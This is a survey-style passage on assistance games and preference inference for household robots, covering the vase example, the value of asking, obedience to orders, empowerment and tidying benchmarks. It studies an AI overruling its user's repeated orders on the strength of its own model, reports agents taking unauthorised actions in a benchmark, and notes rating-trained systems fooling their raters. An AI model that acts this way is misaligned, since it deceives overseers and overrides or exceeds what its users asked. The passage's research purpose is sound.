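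*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that demonstrations leave unclear. The robot estimates how much each feature would vary if people paid attention to it and if they ignored it. It then names the features that people seem to have ignored and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. If a person still ignores a feature after the robot mentions it, they probably don't care about it.

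## Acting on the combined belief: proceed, ask or obey

After combining the evidence from the room with what Alice has said, the robot may still be unsure whether she minds about the vase. It can take the fast route, take the detour, ask her, or do as she says. The best choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and on what the robot could still learn. Researchers study this choice as an assistance game.

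### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the framework, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this difference in information is the big difference between the players. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in the cooperative version the person may also teach, and the robot may act in order to learn.

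In the definition given by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, the game starts with a random draw of an initial state and a set of reward weights, $p(s_0, \theta)$. The person sees both and the robot sees only the state. At each step both of them act, and both try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action, $a^R_t$ is the robot's, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A robot trained to earn good ratings can gain by fooling the people who rate it. In an assistance game it gains nothing by this, because its score depends on the true reward.

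The state of the room enters through $p(s_0, \theta)$. If the initial state had nothing to do with the reward, looking around would tell the robot nothing. In Shah's dissertation, Alice has been acting in the room beforehand, so the robot can start from the belief

$$b_0(\theta) \propto p(s_0 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

and update it after each thing she does or says:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

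Shah describes learning from the state as "instrumentally useful" in this setting. The robot studies the room because this helps it earn reward, so it needs no separate rule telling it to.

The two formulas cover different periods, so the robot doesn't count any walk past the vase twice, and it knows which later changes to the room it made itself. But combining the formulas this way doesn't correct an incorrect likelihood, and it requires a full initial distribution over rewards, which standard RLSP doesn't provide.

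### One plan instead of two stages

The usual alternative is reward learning, in which one module estimates the person's reward and a second module then acts on that estimate. The estimate can be a distribution over rewards, but the second module can't ask the person any questions. An assistive robot handles both estimation and action in a single plan. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah and others, compares the two approaches, and Shah explained the comparison in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

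Suppose Alice wants a pie but is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three use the same crust, so an assistive robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A two-stage robot can't plan this way because the plan has a question in the middle. The option-preserving planner that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used would also make the crust and stop, but it would stop because it is penalized for closing off options, while the assistive robot stops because it expects Alice to answer its question.

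A robot whose only goal is to learn the reward may also ask too many questions. Shah imagines one that starts sensibly by asking when Alice likes to have dinner, then asks what colour she would paint the house, and finally asks where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions concern her reward function. An assistive robot skips the last one because it doesn't expect to need the answer, and it can ask later if that changes.

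The third benefit is that the robot can help with a task while it is still learning what the task is. If it is loading the dishwasher and sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A two-stage robot could watch her bake one pie and help with the next.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all communication happens before any action. An optimal assistive robot can therefore do at least as well as a reward learner with the same model of Alice. Shah said that the paper compares optimal agents without considering how to build them, and the computation is the hard part.

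### When a question is worth asking

In the vase room, the fast route is worth 1 if Alice doesn't mind about the vase and −2 if she does, and the detour is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that she minds, the expected value of the fast route is

$$(1-p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot (-2) = 1 - 3p$$

The robot should therefore take the fast route only if $p$ is below one third. If it can ask first, and Alice's answer is free and always correct, it takes the fast route when she doesn't mind and the detour when she does. Its expected reward is then $1-p$. The value of asking is the difference between this and what the robot could expect without asking:

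$$\text{value of asking} = (1-p) - \max(0,\ 1-3p)$$

| Probability that she minds | Best route without asking | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | fast | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | either | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | detour | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | detour | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 | detour | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The robot reached the probabilities 0.35 and 0.85 earlier, when Alice preferred the clip with the toppled vase after one careful passage and after three, respectively. With one passage, the evidence from the room and the evidence from her answer nearly cancel, and a question is worth more than four times as much as with three.

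Asking is most useful when the robot's actions have nearly equal expected value, which depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If the vase were precious and the fast route were worth −19 when Alice minds, the threshold probability that she minds would fall from one third to 5%. Asking would then be most useful when the robot is 95% sure that she doesn't mind.

Asking Alice a question also interrupts her. If the penalty for interrupting her is 0.2, the robot should ask only when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.8. It should ask when $p$ is 0.35 and take the detour without asking when $p$ is 0.85.

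Suppose also that her answer is right only 90% of the time. If the probability that she minds is 0.35, the question is still worth about 0.5. At 0.85, it is worth nothing, because even if she says she doesn't mind, the probability that she does only falls to 0.39. This is still above one third, so the robot would take the detour whatever she said.

That conclusion should worry a designer because it depends entirely on the robot's belief being right. A robot that counts a filmed passage twice, as in the earlier example with odds of 115 to 1, would value even a perfect answer at less than 0.01. Overconfidence therefore also makes a robot less likely to ask the question that would reveal its mistake.

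### Choosing what to ask

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the robot asks a designer the questions it expects to reveal most about the true reward. Each question offers several reward functions, and the designer picks the one that gives the best behaviour in the training environment. The robot then updates its belief using inverse reward design. The method substantially outperformed plain inverse reward design in test environments, partly because choices between imperfect rewards provide information that a single favourite doesn't.

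The robot can also choose the type of feedback. Milli reports an experiment in which the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. A robot that starts with evidence from a room could therefore reach the comparison stage sooner, at least for the features the room provides information about.

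The most informative question isn't always the most valuable one. In the vase room, a perfect answer provides 0.93 bits of information at a probability of 0.35 and 0.61 bits at 0.85. The second question therefore provides about two thirds as much information as the first, but has less than a quarter of its value. A question about wall colours can provide a full bit and still have no value to a robot that isn't going to paint. However, information is easier to calculate than value because the robot doesn't have to plan what it would do after each answer.

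Both measures assume that Alice knows the answer. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the person is still learning which of several options is best while the robot tries to help. In simulations, a robot that modelled this learning reduced the losses of most kinds of learner. If the robot assumed that the person already knew the best option and only made random errors, the pair could do worse than the person alone. So if Alice bought the vase last week, her first answer about it may deserve less weight than a later one.

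Alice can help the robot by teaching it. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) finds that this can be substantially more efficient than methods based on imitation. In the bandit setting, a person can even use choices purely as a code that tells the robot what the person has learned. But if the robot interprets the code differently than the person intended, the result can be arbitrarily bad. This is an extreme form of the danger Milli found in wrongly assuming that someone is teaching.

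### When an order contradicts the inferred reward

Suppose Alice tells the robot to take the fast route. If the robot treats her order as a noisy choice between the two routes, the order counts for as much as her choice of clip did. Starting from the odds of 35 to 1 inferred from the room, the robot still thinks it 85% likely that she minds, so it disobeys. A second order lowers the probability to 48% and a third to 13%, so Alice has to repeat herself twice before the robot obeys. The robot is too slow to obey because the model treats each order as a fresh choice with its own chance of a slip, when someone who repeats an order has probably not slipped.

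Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed when such disobedience helps. Their robot receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They measure the benefit of deciding by the autonomy advantage:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

If its model is correct, a robot that acts on the average of its belief about the reward weights does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys. The two do equally well at every step only if the person always gives the best order. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. People who made more mistakes had more to gain from such a robot in the end, but it took longer to learn from their orders.

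Milli and colleagues also found that a robot's initial obedience depends on how it estimates the reward. A maximum-likelihood robot has no prior and uses the weights that best explain the orders. If the size of the weights is suitably limited, it follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. No other robot that acts on an estimated reward is more obedient to the first order. A robot with a prior has no such guarantee, and the proposal to start from the state of the room gives the robot a strong prior. In the vase room, this prior leads the robot to overrule Alice, whom the maximum-likelihood robot obeys at once.

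Another advantage of maximum likelihood in that setting is that a wrong estimate of the person's rationality doesn't change what the robot does. The error multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, so the same action stays best. If the robot combines orders with evidence from a room, a wrong estimate can change which action it picks.

The results so far assume that the robot's list of features is complete. To see what happens when it isn't, suppose the robot can move slowly, at medium speed or fast, and speed is the only feature it knows. A positive weight on speed makes fast the best choice, and a negative weight makes slow the best. Medium is never the only best choice, whatever the weight. If Alice orders medium speed because she is in a hurry but doesn't want to wake the baby, the robot will always think she would prefer another speed.

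In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose model of human preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the maximum advantage over an always-obedient robot. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few. More orders don't make up for a missing feature. According to Hadfield-Menell, a robot with an incomplete model of someone's preferences will always have some chance of taking suboptimal actions.

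The proposed check uses the maximum-likelihood robot's obedience to first orders. The robot obeys its first $B$ orders whatever it thinks of them. For each order $o_i$, it fits weights $\hat\theta_i$ to that order alone and asks whether it would have followed the order:

$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_a\, \hat\theta_i \cdot \phi_i(a) = o_i\Big\}$$

Here $\phi_i(a)$ lists the features of action $a$ at step $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. With the right features, the share should be close to 1. If it is noticeably lower, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. With ten trial orders, the check improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not reduce the performance of robots with complete features.

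The check wouldn't work unchanged for a robot that gets its prior from the state of a room. The robot might reject Alice's first order because of that prior, and the rejection wouldn't show whether a feature is missing. A designer could run the check on Alice's orders alone and only then let the robot use the evidence from the room to overrule her.

The case against always obeying is that people make mistakes and leave things out. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The case for deferring is that Alice knows things the robot's model leaves out, and the robot's confidence comes from that same model. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err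 towards obedience until then.

The second argument seems stronger when the order shows that Alice has thought about the vase. "Take the fast route" may mean only that she forgot it, whereas after "Take the fast route and never mind the vase", the state of the room adds little evidence about what she wants. If she says only "Take the fast route", the robot can ask her instead of obeying or overruling her. It only needs to doubt its own model enough to see that asking is worthwhile. If it allows a 10% chance that the vase arrived yesterday, the evidence from the room multiplies the odds that she minds by 6.1 instead of 35. The probability that she minds, given her order, is then about one half, and a question with a 90% reliable answer is worth 0.35 instead of nothing.

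### Assistance games at a larger scale

Solving an assistance game requires planning under uncertainty about the reward, which quickly becomes intractable. Earlier experiments therefore used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

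PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing in this game. An untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so it soon learns that building loses reward. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. Although prediction and action are separate parts of the system, the search accounts for the assistant's uncertainty and what the person will do next. With a simulated person, the best version of PPO built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The person needed 158 building actions with AssistanceZero and 200 alone.

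The researchers also had to choose a model of the person for training the assistant. One candidate approximated Boltzmann rationality, the assumption behind RLSP. It predicted real people's actions very badly and finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. Building a house block by block is unlike avoiding a vase, but the result is a reason to check the rationality assumption before applying it to a new task.

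Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After the first, which was practice, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

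The assistant's initial belief came from training on a dataset of houses, so the experiment doesn't test using a room's state as a prior. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words. And a misplaced block can be removed, whereas a broken vase can't be restored.

Theory has advanced as well. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees the current preference $\theta_t$ and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. The researchers measure how far the pair falls short of a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

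$$\text{regret} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward they actually received in round $t$. Searching all the pairs of policies is hopeless. With only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion. The new algorithms avoid this search and achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. The regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average reward eventually reaches at least 63% of the best possible. If the players agree in advance on a code linking the person's actions to the assistant's policies, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in general unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different, RP and NP, are equal.

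These guarantees assume conditions very different from those in Alice's house. The person, like the assistant, must follow an algorithm, and the person's algorithm must work out a joint plan and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas Alice's robot never observes the true reward. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance, so Alice's wishes couldn't change in response to what the robot did.

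### Helping without inferring a reward

All these methods need a model of how behaviour reveals reward, and some researchers think that this is the weak step. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that people may act against their own goals, may not know their goals and may change them, and that optimising even a slightly wrong reward can do serious harm. It proposes that the robot should instead empower the person, meaning that it should increase the person's influence over what happens next. The measure is the mutual information between the person's present action and later states:

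$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $s^+$ is a state at a random later time. The mutual information $I$ is high when different actions by the person lead to clearly different futures. For example, a robot can raise it by moving an obstacle out of someone's way.

An earlier method, *AvE* (2020), estimated empowerment by simulating random behaviour and measuring how widely the final states varied, which is hard in complex environments. The 2024 method learns a compact representation of which futures follow from which actions, and it measures influence under the person's actual behaviour. It outperformed earlier methods in a grid with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment sets a lower bound on people's average reward. The proof assumes that people's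 possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that people can eventually reach any state. The first assumption ignores the evidence a room can give that some preferences are more likely than others. The second fails once a vase is broken, because people can no longer reach a state in which it is intact.

Worryingly, the formula also gives the robot in the vase room less reason to protect the vase the more careful Alice has been. If she always walks round the vase, none of her actions affects whether it breaks. Breaking it then doesn't reduce her influence as the formula measures it, and might even increase it by clearing her path. A measure based on everything she could do would count the options she loses when the vase breaks, but it would protect things she doesn't care about just as strongly.

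A 2025 blog post, *empowerment assistance*, raises a similar objection to training chatbots on human ratings, because the inferred reward may be inaccurate and the model may learn to exploit it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and others, applies empowerment to agents built on language models, and is listed on Shallow Review's survey page *Assistance games, assistive agents*.

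Empowerment alone doesn't tell a robot to go to the purple door, so a robot that takes requests still has to combine it with something else. *AvE* adds it to an ordinary reward for matters such as avoiding collisions:

$$r = r_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ is as hard for a designer to choose as λ.

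## Learned models that read the scene and the instruction together

A designer can avoid writing down a reward or choosing λ by training a model that takes the scene and the request as input and outputs a placement, a plan or a movement. The relative influence of the scene and the request then depends on the model's training examples, the wording of its prompt and its attention weights, which set how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of the others.

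Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, use Bayes' rule to describe how such a model should combine the two:

$$P(a \mid o, \ell) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(\ell \mid a, o)$$

Here $a$ is the robot's action, $o$ is the camera image and $\ell$ is the instruction. The first factor describes what the robot would do given only the image, and the second favours actions that fit the instruction. This resembles Shah's proposal to use the room as a prior and update it on what Alice says, except that $P(a \mid o)$ is learned from what people demonstrated in similar-looking scenes, so it may contain no information about Alice. The network also doesn't store the two factors separately, so a designer can't simply inspect one or reduce its influence.

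### Tidying from arrangements and examples

Research on tidying robots comes closest to inferring preferences from a room. In *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023), a robot is given a partly arranged scene, such as a pantry with cereal on one shelf and pasta on another, and decides where new groceries go without any instruction. A neural network represents each object as a list of numbers, based on common-sense knowledge about the object and the container it is in. Training moves objects that belong in the same container closer together in this representation. The robot then puts each loose object into the container whose contents are closest to it on average.

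The test scenes followed four rules, such as grouping objects by type or putting one of everything in each container. ConSOR placed every object correctly in 98% to 100% of scenes with familiar objects and 91% to 100% of scenes with new ones. However, it had trained on nearly 2,000 scenes for each rule, so it mainly had to recognise which rule applied. Its input also identified the objects that were already in their proper place, and working out which ones those were would be most of the problem in Bob's untidy room.

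*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) relies on stated preferences instead. A person gives a few example placements, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises them as a rule, here that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and applies the rule to new objects. The system doesn't use the room's existing arrangement. On 96 written scenarios, it chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects, compared with 78.5% when the language model skipped the summary and 97.5% when people wrote the summaries. People can also inspect and correct the model's summary. A real robot using the system put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

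*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tested such systems on real people's arrangements. Its benchmark, PARSEC, contains 432 arrangements by 72 people, who each organised six sets of objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or similar space. The paper's own system, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to extract rules from five of a person's past arrangements. It merges these rules into a list that allows several acceptable places for an object, then reads the list together with the current arrangement, so it combines two sources of evidence, neither of which is a request.

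Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, later tested a system called APOLLO on the same benchmark.

| System | Evidence used | Objects placed correctly on PARSEC |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | five past arrangements and the current one | 61% |
| ContextSortLM | five past arrangements and the current one | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its questions | five past arrangements and the current one | 53% |
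| TidyBot | one past arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | the current arrangement | 37% in familiar spaces, 31% in new kinds of space |

ConSOR's near-perfect results didn't carry over to real people, whose arrangements were more varied and less consistent than the rule-based ones. The systems that used both sources did best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the current arrangement, because TidyBot was also given fewer past arrangements. Counting exact matches probably understates how useful the systems are, since human raters tolerated many variations in placement.

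ContextSortLM did worse in crowded spaces, where it relied too heavily on its summary of the past and sometimes grouped dissimilar objects. The system has no parameter that would correct this weighting error. Ramachandruni and Chernova suggest training a separate model to resolve conflicts between the summary and the current scene.

APOLLO makes part of the weighting explicit. For each user and room, it trains a small model that represents a surface $s$ by

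$$v_s = E_s + c_s + \alpha_s\, g$$

where $E_s$ is what the model has learned about the surface, $c_s$ summarises the objects on it now and $g$ summarises the whole room. The gate $\alpha_s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest of the room matters for that surface. A designer can print out $\alpha_s$, but it multiplies a list of 32 numbers that have no obvious meaning. The system asks a language model for help only when its two best placements are nearly tied, which happened for 23% of objects on PARSEC.

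*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes a more readable alternative that describes people's preferences in terms of practicality, habit, which objects belong together and what is generally appropriate.

Collin and Ayub also built a benchmark with mistakes in the existing arrangement. Misplacing two of ten objects lowered ContextSortLM's score from 0.243 to 0.229 and APOLLO's from 0.359 to 0.354. These small drops may not mean that the systems are good at ignoring mistakes, because ContextSortLM scored no better with ten correctly placed objects than with five and so may have made little use of the scene. A language model generated the benchmark's 30 users and their arrangements.

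In all these tests, the robot only places loose objects. Nobody asks it to change the existing arrangement, and it never has to decide whether to move something already there, so the tests can't show whether a trained model has a status quo bias.

### Common sense in place of known dynamics

RLSP needs a designer to supply the dynamics and a list of features in advance. A language model has already learned about dust, shirts and pantries from text, so the designer can supply less. But this knowledge is about typical households rather than the particular one where the robot works. When Wu and colleagues withheld the person's examples, the language model put only 45.6% of new objects in the right place. Guessing would have scored roughly 30%, since the scenarios offered three or four places on average. The model's placements were sensible but often didn't match what that person wanted.

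Explicit inference can show how much evidence should override the typical case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of households keep potatoes in the fridge, and that a potato turns up there 90% of the time in those households and 10% of the time in the others. After finding one potato in Alice's fridge, the robot should put the probability that she keeps them there at 32%. After a second, independent sighting, the probability should rise to 81%. A designer using a trained model would have to test whether the model changes its answer after one sighting, after ten, or never.

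Trained models can also give a single observation too much weight. For example, ContextSortLM's summary is sensitive to stray objects, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. None of these systems explicitly models how an object got where it is, so they have no equivalent of RLSP's distinction between what a person arranged and what merely happened.

### When the scene suggests a different task

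Few studies deliberately test models on scenes that suggest one task while the instruction asks for another. The clearest tests use vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. Fang and colleagues took simulated scenes in which the models had learned one task and asked for a different task that was also possible there. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%. With no instruction, π0.5 still completed the original tasks 51.7% of the time, and OpenVLA-OFT 69.1%.

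As with status quo bias, the scene overrides the request, but here it happens because people had demonstrated only a few tasks in each scene, so the models learned to associate the scene with those tasks. Removing the familiar object from one set of scenes raised the average success rate on new tasks across three models from 20% to 40%.

Fang and colleagues also added an explicit control for the instruction's influence. The robot computes one action from the image alone and another from the image and instruction together, then exaggerates the difference:

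$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{image}})$$

Suppose the image alone would make the robot move its gripper 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. With ω = 1, the robot still moves 4 cm left. With ω = 1.5 it moves 1 cm left, and with ω = 2, 2 cm right.

This control works much like λ and is also hard to set. The researchers chose 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT because these values gave the best performance, and larger values made the movements less accurate. When a separately trained model supplied the image-only action, π0.5's success on new tasks rose to 21.7%, and it did the old task in 36.2% of trials.

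Strengthening the instruction helps only if the instruction directs the robot correctly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction can also trigger a memorised movement. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, π0.5 reached for the requested object in only 42 of 200 trials, and usually went to where that object had been during training. Yet the model's attention from the object's name had shifted to the object's new position, so someone who inspected only this attention might have expected the robot to succeed.

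To find the cause, the researchers separately blocked each of two routes by which the instruction affects movement. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times. The count fell to 0 when they stopped the instruction from affecting how the model processed the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route from instruction to movement. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in familiar scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem. Strengthening the instruction's effect on image processing while suppressing the direct route raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

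Changing the training data can also make a model rely more on instructions. *CAST* (2025) compared two otherwise identical models, one of which was also trained on counterfactual labels (alternative instructions for the same scenes). When a scene allowed several plausible tasks, the model trained with these labels succeeded twice as often as the other.

These experiments show how hard the weighting is to inspect, but they don't test how a model weighs evidence about a household against a request. Researchers could test that by asking a model to make the same change in many homes and varying the strength of the evidence in each home that the residents would object.

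### Clarifying an ambiguous request

A language model can also help interpret evidence while a separate model learns an explicit reward. In *Masked IRL*, the language model receives an ambiguous instruction, a person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around a laptop, for example, suggests what "Stay away" refers to. The language model then lists which of 19 measurements of the scene matter, and training penalises the reward model for responding to the others:

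$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \sum_j (1-m_j)\, \big| r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell) \big|\right]$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if measurement $j$ matters and 0 if it doesn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to that measurement. This worked better than deleting the supposedly irrelevant measurements, because the language model sometimes marked the wrong ones.

The language model clarified 76.4% of the ambiguous instructions correctly. Clarification raised the accuracy of its lists (F1 score) from 0.670 to 0.783. The score was 0.882 for instructions that were clear from the start. With clear instructions, the method needed up to 4.7 times less data than one that used language only as an input to the reward model.

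*Masked IRL* uses a demonstration as its extra evidence and compares it with the shortest path, which shows what someone indifferent to the laptop would do. RLSP similarly considers what would have happened to the vase if Alice didn't care about it. A language model might be able to compare a room with what the model would expect if nobody had taken any care, though *Masked IRL* doesn't test this.

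### Noticing what nobody mentioned

Other benchmarks test whether models respect unstated conditions they could discover in their environment. *NormAct* (2026) gives planners ordinary household goals in scenes where a social norm that nobody mentions should affect how they proceed. Three planners based on multimodal language models didn't follow such norms reliably without prompting. A designer may therefore need to tell a model to consider the norms even when the evidence for them is in view.

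Results also depend on the request and the model. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agents took unauthorised actions in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, and in an average of 8.4% of runs for the other kinds of task. Among models that completed similar shares of their tasks, the highest overall rate of unauthorised actions was 4.7 times the lowest.

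Agents often fail because they don't look for the relevant evidence. In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, a user wants to share a pair of earbuds with a colleague to listen to a podcast. The agent should check the audio settings and switch to mono so that each person hears everything. In 156 partly successful runs where the agent could have found the information it needed, one common failure was acting without checking things such as the calendar or existing settings. Giving models more time to reason raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The study used models available in early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

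RLSP avoids this problem by assuming that the robot knows the full state of the room. A robot using a trained model would have to notice the vase before the vase's condition could affect its actions.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also had experts check that the hidden requirements reflected shared expectations instead of one author's idiosyncrasies. This makes the scoring fairer, but it also lets a model pass by knowing what most users want. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would notice that Alice, unlike most people, keeps her potatoes in the fridge.
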